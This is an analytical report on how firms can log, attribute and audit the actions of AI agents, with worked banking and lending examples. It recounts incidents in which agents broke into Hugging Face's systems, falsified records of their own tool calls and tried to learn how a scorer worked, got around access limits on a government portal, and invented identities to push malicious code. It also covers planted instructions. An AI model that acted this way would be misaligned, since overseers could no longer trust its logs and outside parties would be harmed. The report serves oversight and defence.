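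Clinton gives an example of reading an agent's reasoning afterwards. Anthropic had an agent that helped with security incidents and could read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft documents. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before a human had arrived and asked a second agent, which could write code, to prepare a fix. The chat messages showed what it had done. The team then read its reasoning, where the agent had written that it had finished its task, that no human was there, and that it might fix the problem itself.

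That explanation is plausible and would help a team decide what to restrict next, but Clinton doesn't report any test of whether it was the real cause. The reliability of such text is a separate problem. The safeguard that worked was human review of the code before it reached production. TechTarget is also right to include the model version, because in this example the upgrade was the only change Anthropic had made.

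For now, it makes sense for a firm to keep the agent's reasoning where available, label it as model-generated text, and store it separately from the authorisation record. An investigator can use it as a lead, but nobody should use it as proof that the agent had permission.

### What the security operations centre needs

Analysts need a few reliable fields quickly, in the system they already watch, to detect a problem. Clinton recommends a stream into the SIEM over a vendor's dashboard that someone has to remember to check. The stream must distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If a loan officer's account opens two hundred customer files in a minute, an analyst will react differently depending on whether the officer or her agent opened them.

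Once analysts have detected a problem, they need to know what is still running. Goli wants a tested procedure for halting the agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling any queued actions. The last step is easy to forget, but without it an email the agent has already scheduled may still go out after the agent is halted. Clinton suggests preparing several levels of shutdown, from disabling every connection to blocking write operations in one system. A bank could then stop the agent from sending email while loan officers keep using it to look up files.

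Containing an incident quickly matters more with agents than with people, because an agent can do a lot before it is stopped. Clinton cites a report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. That figure covers human insiders, so it doesn't show how long firms take with agents.

Reconstruction requires more data but can be done more slowly. Goli wants one linked record that connects the task, tool calls, authorisation decisions, data access, messages between agents and final actions. Goli also warns that an agent shouldn't quietly treat a blocked request as an instruction to find another route. That may have happened with the broker's email, but an investigator can only tell if the refusal and the second attempt share an identifier.

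Not every agent justifies this expense. Goli accepts less evidence for an agent that summarises public documents than for one that can move money or send messages outside the firm.

### What the CISO has to show

The CISO has to explain the bank's decisions as well as the agent's actions. A column in Infosecurity Magazine recommends documenting, before anything goes wrong, who may approve an agent and at what level of autonomy, how staff escalate unexpected behaviour, and who owns each agent. For the email agent, this would mean a named person's dated approval to connect it to both the customer files and the mail server.

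The column argues that such documents hold up better under legal scrutiny than security tools do. It cites no decided case and acknowledges that no court has yet ruled in a major lawsuit over executives' liability for an agent's actions. The argument is a reasonable prediction, but it is not established.

Documents can also describe a control without showing that it worked, and the CISO needs evidence that it did. As Goli points out, a policy of least privilege (giving each agent only the access it needs) doesn't prove that the agent had only that access on the day of an incident.

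In an SC Media column, the head of TrustCloud, a compliance software company, argues that firms should test controls continuously instead of sampling a small share once a year. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but his argument applies well to agents because a vendor can replace the model between two annual audits. The bank could send its gateway a dummy email with a fake account number every day and keep the results. An auditor would learn much more about the block from a year of those results than from one successful demonstration.

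Ownership is hardest to prove when an agent uses a person's access. Clinton distinguishes an agent with its own account and a single job from an assistant that an employee uses at her keyboard, where she is accountable for the outcome. Between these are agents that use a person's identity in systems the person isn't watching, and he considers accountability for them ambiguous. The email agent could easily be one of these. The loan officer gave it the task and a colleague approved the message, but neither watched it read the customer's file.

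### Surveys on liability and visibility

Splunk's 2026 CISO report found that 78% of CISOs worry about personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier, and that 96% are responsible for AI governance and risk management, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Splunk sells software for collecting and searching logs. The magazine doesn't describe the sample or give the wording of the questions, so it isn't clear how worried someone had to be to count. The liability figure covers security incidents in general, so the whole increase shouldn't be attributed to AI agents.

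*The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), an article by the director of content marketing at the market research company IDC, reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents and that 35% can't shut down a rogue agent once it is deployed. The article doesn't describe the sample or define a basic control, and it ends by promoting IDC's research service. It also cites an unnamed survey in which most organisations said they couldn't verify what their agents do across business systems.

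TechTarget cites a Google Cloud survey of 3,466 senior business leaders. More than half had deployed agents, and 39% had more than ten in production. Google sells such agents, and the adoption figures don't show whether anyone could audit what those agents did. SC Media cites a Verizon report in which 45% of employees used AI tools on company devices, two-thirds of them through personal accounts. Firms will struggle to log activity in those accounts, though many of the tools are probably chatbots that take no actions.

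These figures all suggest that firms adopt AI faster than they learn to monitor it, which is plausible. But most of them come from companies with a commercial interest in the findings, and none shows how many banks could reconstruct a particular agent's action.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. The incident shows in unusual detail how a well-resourced company tries to establish what its agents did. It can't show how often a bank's agent would misbehave because, as OpenAI stresses in its technical report, the tests ran without many of the safeguards it gives customers.

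OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before the intrusion. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using a shared software service to post messages to each other. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders investigated another alert and found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials, but testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

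Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that the breach was a failure of incident response, and also points to gaps in monitoring. The June alert supports that conclusion. A more detailed log would not have helped much if the person reading it still considered the behaviour acceptable in a hacking test.

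The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's timeline shows no alert for those days. On 17 July, after reading about the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity by accounts on OpenAI's internal systems finally led OpenAI to the answer. According to OpenAI, that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators following it found an outside storage account that the agents had used, which had Hugging Face credentials among its preserved files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also seen the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

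Attribution thus depended on records that two companies held separately. OpenAI had the credentials and the link to its test, and Hugging Face could confirm that an intruder had taken the credentials from it. This step required neither an agent's reasoning nor a complete log of tool calls. A bank investigating an agent that reached a supplier's systems would also need the supplier's cooperation, and the two should probably agree in advance on whom to call.

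Many of OpenAI's research workloads also used one shared credential for the software service, so the credential alone couldn't identify which agent had acted. Goli's demand for a unique identity is meant to solve this problem. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads after the July outage.

### What the outside investigators could establish

Attributing the attack to OpenAI did not establish what individual agents had done or why. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They found that roughly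 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The records still had significant gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed a timeline and checked it against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. The timestamps TechTarget asks for would have saved them a lot of work. Most transcripts also lacked some activity, and the investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the days that mattered.

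In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their own tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found cases that were small tests and easy to spot, but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts the investigators received, unless the logs and the transcripts were separate records.

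The agents' reasoning was most useful for questions about motive. In it, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and explained why they were joining anyway. Yet the two reports differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their test problems, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many were already confident that their own problems had no solution. Both groups had access to the reasoning, so keeping the text doesn't guarantee that reviewers will agree on what it means.

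There was also far too much transcript text to read, so Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits to have AI agents search it. The agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators say they can't rule out deception in its analysis. A bank's security team won't have that budget for one incident, which is a strong argument for short, structured action records that a person can check directly.

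According to The Decoder, METR wants a full investigation to cover more than this, including which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning evolved, and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. A bank could record which safeguards were active, but only the model's developer can examine the training runs.

OpenAI's response gives models' reasoning a larger role in detection. The company plans to have software monitor the reasoning and actions of every model connected to tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after something concerning surfaces. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and the independent investigators' scope did not include assessing the planned fixes.

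OpenAI now expects human responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. This may be the more convincing change. Under that rule, responders could well have stopped the test after the June alert.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian case is closer to ordinary use. An OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, found a way around them and reached files that weren't public. According to Goli, this happened on 18 June, but nobody notified Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, until 10 September, 84 days later.

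Goli treats the delay as a failure to surface the agent's activity quickly. The two dates would also fit OpenAI discovering the access early and reporting it late. Goli doesn't give the date when someone first recognised what the agent had done, which is needed to decide between these explanations. Goli also cites press coverage instead of a statement from the agency, and doesn't identify the record that revealed the access or the one that linked it to OpenAI.

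A bank can easily avoid the same uncertainty. Its incident file should record when the agent acted, when a system raised an alert, when a person understood it, and when the bank told the affected party. If the file contains only the first and last times, an examiner can see that the bank was slow but not which part of its process failed.

The portal's log might not have helped much either. Such a log can show which files a visitor opened, but a network address rarely reveals what task the agent had or whether anyone had authorised it to bypass a restriction. If records of the task and authorisation exist, whoever ran the agent has them.

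### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, contained its incident much faster. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the source of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The team found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines.

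Network traffic therefore revealed the event, and the transcript showed which agent was responsible and what it had been doing. Attribution was much easier than in the Hugging Face case because AISI owned the machines, ran the agents and kept the transcripts. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test with automated scans and human experts, and found 19 actions outside the test's scope in ten runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

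Goli uses the case to show the value of visibility, but the one-hour figure needs context because the behaviour began on 25 July and had gone on for up to three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring detected the traffic only afterwards and that it did not monitor the test as it ran. In the meantime, the agent had invented identities to pressure a maintainer of the software project into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

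None of the three practitioners lists network traffic as a record to keep, although Clinton wants all of an agent's outbound traffic to pass through a proxy, which could log it. This case suggests keeping ordinary network monitoring however good the agent's own log is. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, Jungco adds that tamper-resistant logs should cover changes of identity as well as the agent's actions and tool use, which fits this case well.

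AISI also had no clear written limit to compare the agent's behaviour against. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and that they were not "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Most people would call inventing identities to deceive a stranger unacceptable even without a rule. But in a less extreme case, such as the email to the broker, a reviewer would struggle to show a violation if the bank had never written down what the agent could send and to whom.

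AISI says it also can't yet be certain from the transcripts when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, or to what extent it thought the people it contacted were part of a fictional test.

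## The record of what was done

Reviewers can determine what an agent did from a well-designed log, even if they may never be able to tell from transcripts what it understood. An action record is the stored account of a tool call and its context. It is sufficient if a reviewer who wasn't there can use it to reconstruct the call's effect and decide whether the call broke the firm's rules. What the record must contain therefore depends on those rules. A bank whose only rule is "no email may contain an account number" needs the text of every email and little else. If the bank also requires an employee to approve each email, it has to record who approved it and when.

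For the bank's email agent, a basic record would have six fields:

- the tool
- the full arguments, which for an email are the recipient, subject and text
- the result that the tool returned
- the time
- the gateway's decision and the rule behind it
- the person who approved the call, or a note that it needed no approval

The last field needs its note because, if it were empty, an auditor couldn't tell whether no approval was needed or nobody had recorded it. A real bank would want more fields, including the model version, but six are enough to show how a log can fail.

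### Measuring what a log leaves out

Nian and colleagues propose measures that start from all calls relevant to the firm's policies, including any missing from the log. Action coverage is the share of those calls that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of required fields that the log keeps for the calls it contains. Logging every call only as "email tool called" gives perfect coverage but very low fidelity. If the log instead keeps every detail of one call in five and omits the rest, fidelity is perfect but coverage is only 20%.

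Neither measure shows whether an auditor can follow the course of the work. To assess this, Nian and colleagues divide a run into phases, which are unbroken stretches of the same kind of activity, such as looking things up or retrying after a refusal. Phase coverage is the share of phases that an auditor can recognise from the log. Gap burden is the amount of activity in the missing phases, in steps or in time. Both are needed because a log with 90% phase coverage could be missing one step or a thousand.

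Policy decidability is the share of the firm's rules for which an auditor can determine compliance or violation from the log. Detection latency is the time between a violation and the point when the log first contains enough evidence to establish it.

Most of these measures require knowing what happened, which the log alone can't establish. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, could only estimate how much of the agents' activity was missing from their records. A bank can do better for completed actions by comparing the gateway's log with those of the mail server and database. But this comparison won't reveal a missing refusal, because a blocked email never reaches the mail server. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in phase coverage, because a log without a refusal looks the same whether no refusal occurred or nobody recorded it. They suggest marking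 the start and end of each phase. The bank could also set up the program that runs the agent to number each request before sending it to the gateway, so that a missing refusal leaves a gap in the numbers.

### The broker's email in numbers

Suppose the agent made ten calls while handling the broker's query: seven look-ups, the email that the gateway blocked, the email that an employee approved, and a note in the customer's file. Suppose also that the bank's log includes only calls that reach a tool, so it omits the blocked email, and that it has no field for the approver.

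| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 9 of 10 calls appear | 90% |
| Record fidelity | 5 of 6 fields survive for each call that appears | 83% |
| Phase coverage | Look-ups, approved email and note are visible; the refused attempt isn't | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Gap burden | The refused attempt was one call | 1 step |
| Policy decidability | 2 of the 3 rules below give an answer | 67% |

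The log contains 45 of the 60 entries it should, or 75%. Coverage and fidelity are both higher than this because fidelity does not count the missing call.

Suppose the bank has three rules. The first forbids account numbers in any email that leaves the bank. The auditor can confirm that the agent complied by reading the sent email.

Another rule requires approval from an employee other than the one who gave the agent its task. The log shows that the gateway held the email and later released it, so someone presumably approved it, but it doesn't show whether that was the loan officer herself or someone else. A colleague did approve the email, but the bank can't prove that it followed the rule.

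The remaining rule requires the agent to report any refusal to a person before trying again. The agent didn't do this, but the log doesn't record the refusal, so a checking program would report compliance. This is worse than an undecidable rule because nobody would know to look further. The 67% for decidability counts this rule as a success because it measures whether a rule gets an answer, not whether the answer is right. Phase coverage would reveal the problem if the bank knew the refusal had happened, but decidability alone would not.

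### Why more logging doesn't help

Nian and colleagues give a short proof that logging more events of the same kind can't make the approval rule decidable. F is the set of fields the rule requires, and R is the set of all fields the log preserves about the steps that could help decide the rule, including any separate approval step. An auditor can decide the rule only if R contains every field in F. When no record includes the approver, R lacks a field in F, so the rule is undecidable. The bank could log ten million calls with the same five fields and still be unable to show that the right person approved any of them.

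Nian and colleagues admit that this proposition isn't a deep result. It also applies only when a field is missing from the entire pool. If the log named the approver of an earlier, harmless email in the same run, the pool would contain an approver field and the proposition would no longer apply, but the auditor still wouldn't know who approved the email to the broker. A firm should therefore check that each call that matters has the required fields, not just that they appear somewhere in the log.

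The averages can mislead in the same way. Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if coverage, fidelity and most of their other measures meet thresholds chosen for that deployment, but they offer no method for choosing them. Detection latency has no threshold, so a run can count as auditable even if a violation takes a long time to establish. A bank that required 80% coverage and 80% fidelity would accept the log above. It seems better to start from the written rules, list the fields each one requires, and treat any missing field as a design fault. The bank could perhaps tolerate a missing record of a look-up, but it should not accept one for an email or payment.

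It is less clear how badly today's agents perform on these measures. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that found 617 security weaknesses, 64% of them in tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Such weaknesses make a log less trustworthy, but they don't show which fields it lacks. Nian and colleagues also haven't applied all their measures to a single deployed system and carried an audit through to a verdict.

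The "Auditability Card" is more immediately useful because a CISO could send its six questions to a vendor before buying an agent. The questions are which actions a system records, which phases it covers, which policies someone can check, how far responsibility can be traced, what protects the record, and what happens if logs are missing.

### Customer checks at a lender

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) gives the clearest account of these problems in a regulated firm. It describes agents that carried out "Know Your Customer" checks, which lenders use to establish who an applicant is, for a consumer credit product in the United States. Employees and a rules-based system had previously handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days.

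In the new system, a coordinating agent directed four others. They verified identity documents, retrieved credit bureau data, worked out which bank-transfer policies applied, and determined whether the applicant needed extra verification. The coordinating agent then recommended that the lender pass or reject the applicant, or refer the case to a person.

The system logged its tool calls from the start, and engineers could use the logs for debugging. But the entries didn't include the applicant's case number, so an auditor starting from a rejected applicant couldn't reliably find which documents the agents had retrieved or which policies they had checked for that person. This is a legal problem for a lender, because Regulation B requires it to give rejected applicants accurate reasons for the decision.

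The team solved this by requiring a case identifier in every tool call and storing it with every response. The existing tools had no place for one, so developers had to change, retest and revalidate each of them. Internal auditors could then reconstruct all the tool calls in a case from its number. The identifier also keeps audits practical as the log grows, because an auditor retrieves only the events in one case.

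The team also had to record the messages between agents, because tool calls alone did not show which document had contributed to which outcome. One agent retrieved a document, another reasoned about it and a third assembled the recommendation. A bank with a single email agent can skip this step, but it should check whether its tools accept a case identifier before it connects them. Adding the identifier later was a substantial job even for a system with only a few kinds of tools.

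### An outdated policy

The most consequential failure in the deployment came from an outdated policy rather than an attack. The lender's compliance team had dropped the extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy document reached the system but still needed a person's sign-off, so the agents kept applying the old version and put customers through unnecessary checks. Internal audit found the error, which neither the agents nor the operational monitoring had caught. Guda and colleagues don't report how long it lasted or how many customers it affected.

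Their account is also inconsistent about the order of events. They blame the delay on the sign-off step in one place, but elsewhere describe that step, together with a check of the policy's version, as the remedy introduced after the failure. This makes it hard to judge whether the current controls would prevent a repeat.

The system now records each policy document's identifier, version and time of retrieval. An auditor can therefore see which policy the agents applied, but even a perfect log of tool calls wouldn't show that it was out of date. The auditor needs the compliance team's records for that. Guda and colleagues propose sending affected cases to a person whenever a newer version is awaiting approval. This seems sensible, although every policy change would create extra manual work.

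### What the deployment achieved

About four in five cases got a same-day result without human review, and the rest took up to a week. This is a clear improvement for most applicants, but cases that went to a person may have taken longer than under the old process. Guda and colleagues don't give a median time for those cases.

The figures also exclude roughly one in nine applicants, who had only one working contact channel and couldn't complete the required two-factor authentication. If four in five of the remaining applicants received a same-day result, about 71% of all applicants did. The agents never handled the excluded applicants, so an auditor sampling case files wouldn't find them.

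All of this comes from people reporting on their own system. The lender's operational and audit records are confidential, so outsiders can't check the results. Guda and colleagues have published software that implements their controls, but it uses synthetic data, so running it wouldn't show what happened at the lender. The account is still fairly credible on the failures, which a team has little reason to invent. The claim that the new records consistently satisfied internal reviewers deserves more caution.

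### Five conditions and a proof

Guda and colleagues derive five conditions that every case should meet:

1. Every event carries the case identifier, and the event numbers have no gaps.
2. Every tool call stays within what the agent's role and task allow. The team included this partly because access reviews had found that the agents' accounts had excessive permissions.
3. Every policy the agents used was approved and in force at the time.
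4. The model received only selected fields, with personal information removed.
5. An auditor can reconstruct the tools, policies, redactions and factors behind the decision from the case identifier alone.

They call a case compliant if it meets all five, which is a narrower claim than saying the lender obeyed the law. Before the lender finalises the decision, a program checks the file and labels it complete, incomplete or failed. Cases labelled incomplete or failed go to a person.

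The theorem is that the program labels a file complete exactly when the case meets all five conditions. The first part of the proof concerns the gateway, which checks permissions, data boundaries and policy before it runs a tool. The gateway writes a completion entry only after those checks have passed and the tool has run, so the entry is evidence that the checks took place. The second part concerns the program that reviews the file. Each condition has a test, and a failed test stops the program before it labels the file complete. So if a file is labeled complete, the case meets all five conditions. Conversely, if the case meets all five, no test stops the program, and it labels the file complete.

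The theorem is limited because one of the program's tests directly checks whether the case satisfies the conditions. The proof therefore largely confirms that the program checks what its designers specified. The design is still useful in practice because the lender learns of any missing evidence before it rejects the applicant, when a person can still correct the decision.

### Calls that bypass the gateway

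The proof assumes that every tool call passes through the gateway. Suppose a developer writes a script that lets the agent reach the mail server directly. The gateway doesn't record or number the email, so the sequence has no gap. The program can then label the file complete even though it omits an email that broke a rule. Guda and colleagues call this kind of bypass the main way the guarantee fails in practice. Calls to the model itself must also pass through the gateway, because an unrecorded call could include personal information that should have been removed.

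For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover tools that an AI vendor runs on its own servers, such as Anthropic's web search.

A bank can make the assumption more credible by giving the mail server's credentials only to the gateway. It can also compare the two logs every day and investigate any email the agent's account sent without a matching gateway entry. This comparison would probably persuade an auditor more than the formal proof, because it tests the assumption the proof depends on.

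The proof also assumes that the log contains every field the tests need, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the systems supplying permissions and policy labels are correct. The outdated policy shows why correct labels matter. The lender's system still listed the old version as approved, so a program relying on that label could have declared the affected files complete, even though Guda and colleagues treat the use of that version as a violation of the third condition.

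A complete file also doesn't show that the decision was right. An applicant might plant a false value or a hidden instruction in a form field. If the resulting decision is consistent with the lender's policy, Guda and colleagues' audit check won't detect the manipulation.

The email to the broker could pass in much the same way. Both attempts went through the gateway, an employee approved the second, and the bank's policy was current. The broker no longer represented the customer when the bank sent him the information, but none of the six fields records whether a recipient still represents the customer. To catch this, the bank would have to add the recipient's current authority as a required field, and the gateway would have to look it up before releasing the email.

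### A proposed common format

Firms currently choose their own fields, which makes it hard to combine logs from different vendors. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common format in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Each record has twelve mandatory fields:

- its own identifier, the identifier of the preceding record, and a digest of that record, which helps to reveal later changes
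- the time and session
- the agent's identifier and software version
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
- the level of trust in the agent's identity
- whether the record was written before, during or after the action

The last field is a useful addition, made after developers who had built software to Sharif's March 2026 version pointed out that it was missing. A log entry written after an email has left can't show that anyone checked the email first. The August version therefore requires systems to record a refused decision before the action would have run. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, it also calls for two linked records of every action that changes something outside the agent, one for the authorisation and one for the result. However, the field is only a declaration, so a system could label a late record as an early one, either by design or through a fault.

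The format is weaker on the details needed for the broker's email:

| Needed for the broker's email | In the August draft |
|---|---|
| Tool | Mandatory for tool calls |
| Full arguments | Digest only |
| Result | Mandatory outcome, such as "success" or "denied"; digest of the content |
| Time | Mandatory |
| Gateway's decision and rule | Decision recorded as an outcome; rule and reasons for refusal optional |
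| Approver | Optional |

A digest is a short code computed from a text. If the bank has kept a copy of the blocked draft, an auditor can recompute the digest and confirm that the copy matches. Without the copy, the auditor can't tell whether the draft contained an account number. To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record, but lets firms keep them in a separate system linked by the record's identifier. A bank needs that second system so that auditors can check the rule against account numbers, just as they need the approver's name to check the approval rule.

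A more serious weakness is that the draft doesn't require the record to identify who approved an action. It has an optional field for a human who intervenes in or overrides an action, but an employee who clicks "approve" may not count as doing either. When an agent escalates a decision, the record must name the person or system that receives the request, but this doesn't establish who approved it. The model's identifier is also optional, although the version of the agent's software is mandatory. A bank adopting the format should make both optional fields mandatory in its own rules.

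Storage space is a poor reason to leave them out. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes of storage a year before compression. The estimate excludes the full texts in the separate system, which would take more space and need much stricter access controls.

The draft is not an official standard. The IETF's tracker listed the March version as an individual draft with no publication stream, and the August version expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. The August version still treats the AI Act's logging duties as effective from August 2026, although the EU postponed them in July. It also applies the act's minimum fields for remote biometric identification to high-risk systems generally. The format is a reasonable starting point for a bank's engineers, but using it wouldn't show that the bank complies with the act.

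### Linking records across systems

Even a good gateway log has to be matched with records from the database, the mail server and any outside service. Software engineers already do this with trace identifiers. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit for monitoring software, gives each request a trace identifier and each step its own identifier and a pointer to the step that caused it. If every system passes these on, an investigator can put the steps of a request in order without guessing from timestamps.

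The record needs a case identifier as well as a trace identifier. The mortgage application may involve dozens of requests over several weeks, each with its own trace, so the bank needs the case number to find them all. Monitoring teams often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow software but unsuitable for audit, because the trace of the disputed email may not have been kept.

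*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual IETF draft, makes a competing proposal that the user's system, the agent and each outside service keep separate records linked by a shared trace identifier. In its example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Linked records would help to establish whether the fault lay with the user's agent, the booking agency's agent or the airline's agent.

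This arrangement suits a bank that works with outside suppliers, since no single gateway can record everything. But it works only if every participant passes on the identifier and keeps its records. Kühlewind and Birkholz also point out that the existing web standard for passing on trace identifiers would need to be extended to include identity, delegation and authorisation. With today's identifiers, an auditor could follow the request from the agent to the mail server and still not know who authorised the email.

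## Who acted and why it was allowed

The mail server's log entry for the broker's email contains a single identity, that of the account that connected to the server. To establish who sent the email, an auditor needs four:

| Identity | For the broker's email | Why the others can't replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model and its version | The vendor can change the model while the agent keeps its name |
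| Agent | The bank's email agent, under its own identifier | One agent may work for fifty loan officers |
| Principal (the person or firm the agent acts for) | The loan officer who gave it the task, and the bank that employs her | One loan officer may use several agents |
| Credential | The account or token the agent connected with | Several agents may share it |

When an employee does the work herself, the last three mostly coincide, so logs often have one field for all of them.

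### Shared and borrowed accounts

Suppose the bank runs four agents for thirty loan officers, and all four share one service account (an account meant for software). The database log shows that this account read the customer's file at 14:02. That entry fits 120 combinations of agent and loan officer. An investigator can try to narrow them down by comparing the entry's time with those in the gateway's log, but this becomes guesswork if several agents were reading files at once.

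Goli warns about borrowed user tokens as well as shared accounts. If the agent connects with the loan officer's own token, the log shows her reading the file even if she was at lunch. This is arguably worse than a shared account, because an auditor may wrongly conclude that she acted instead of seeing that the log doesn't identify who did.

In their draft on auditing agents, Kühlewind and Birkholz want each agent to have its own short-lived credential, tied to a secret key that the agent's software generates and keeps. A "bearer" token works for anyone who has a copy, so a log entry made with one proves only that someone had the token. An entry that required the agent's key is much better evidence of which agent connected. Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest a label that distinguishes AI agents from programs operated by people. The principal still needs a separate field, because the agent's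 credential doesn't show who gave it the task.

### Access beyond the task

The lender that used agents for customer checks failed an audit because of the agents' accounts, although nobody had misused them. Guda and colleagues explain that the lender's access system was built for human employees with defined job duties. It had no procedure for limiting an account to what one agent needed, so the agents ran on service accounts with far wider permissions. Access reviews then found permissions that no agent's role could justify.

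A log records only what an agent did. If the email agent opened one customer file, the log doesn't show whether its account could have opened all the others. To prove that a limit existed, the bank needs a dated copy of the agent's permissions, a reason for each, and ideally the results of test calls that the system refused. Goli also wants permissions to match the agent's current task instead of staying as they were at deployment. The email agent would then lose access to the customer's file once the mortgage application closed.

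Guda and colleagues go further and argue that a firm is in breach of the EU AI Act as soon as its agent has access to tools that the agent's instructions for use don't cover. That is a possible reading of Article 26, which requires firms to take measures to use a high-risk system as instructed. But the duty doesn't apply yet, so it is too early to know whether regulators will agree.

Their operational argument for narrow permissions is easier to check. If an outside service accepts *R* calls an hour and each case needs *d* calls to it, the system can process at most *R*/*d* cases an hour, and the service with the lowest ratio limits the whole system. For example, a credit bureau that accepts 600 calls an hour can support 300 cases an hour at two calls per case, but only 100 at six. Narrow permissions help only if they prevent needless calls that the agent would otherwise make.

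### Recording a chain of delegation

Attribution gets harder when one agent hands work to another. In the lender's system, this left it unclear which agent had made a decision. The bank would have the same problem if its email agent asked a second agent to look up the customer's finances. It should record each transfer of authority separately:

| From | To | Authority passed on | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
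| Loan officer | Email agent | Read this customer's file; send email about this application | End of the day |
| Email agent | Look-up agent | Read the income and debt fields of this file | After 30 minutes |
| Look-up agent | Database | None; the agent presents the authority above with its request | Not applicable |

The database should then log the call under the look-up agent's identity, with the loan officer as principal and a reference to the transfer that permitted the call. An auditor can work backwards from this entry to check that nobody passed on more authority than they had. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the chain must be append-only, so that no agent can remove or reorder the agents before it. Otherwise, the look-up agent could drop the email agent from the chain and appear to have received its task directly from the loan officer.

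### The authorisation record

The delegation chain shows what an agent could do in general. An authorisation record is the stored decision to allow or refuse one particular call. For the email that went out, a good one would contain:

- the decision: held for approval, then released
- the policy: the rule on outgoing email, with its version number
- the inputs: the recipient, the text, and whatever the gateway looked up about the broker
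- the permissions in force at that moment, with their expiry
- the human approval: who gave it, when, and what was on her screen

The bank has to store the permissions themselves, because a look-up a year later would return that year's permissions.

In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) propose a suitable container for them, called a Security Context. The system creates one when work begins. It contains the user, her role, the data and tools she may access through the agent, an expiry time, and what started the work, such as a chat message, an alert or a schedule. Nothing can change it while the work runs, and later components may receive a narrower version but never a broader one. The system refuses any request that arrives without a Security Context, and it logs every refusal with the rule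 the request broke.

The Security Context has no field for the agent or the model. The architecture records both with each finding an agent produces, but a bank whose agent sends emails should add fields for both to the Security Context.

### Why software outside the model should decide

A model's output depends on everything it has read, including text from outsiders. If the broker's message contained the false sentence "the customer has renewed my mandate", the model might well accept it. Asking the same model whether the email is permitted wouldn't add an independent check, because the sentence could influence that answer too. Separate software can apply a fixed rule to facts from the bank's own systems. It returns the same decision for the same inputs, so an auditor can rerun the check.

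The gateway in Guda and colleagues' design logs every refusal, and it logs each permitted call before the tool runs and again after it finishes. If the system crashes during a call, the log contains a start without a completion, so an investigator knows where to look.

Fatouros and colleagues apply the same principle to instructions. Their system can load a file about the organisation's rules and contacts into the model's prompt, but the file cannot grant permissions.

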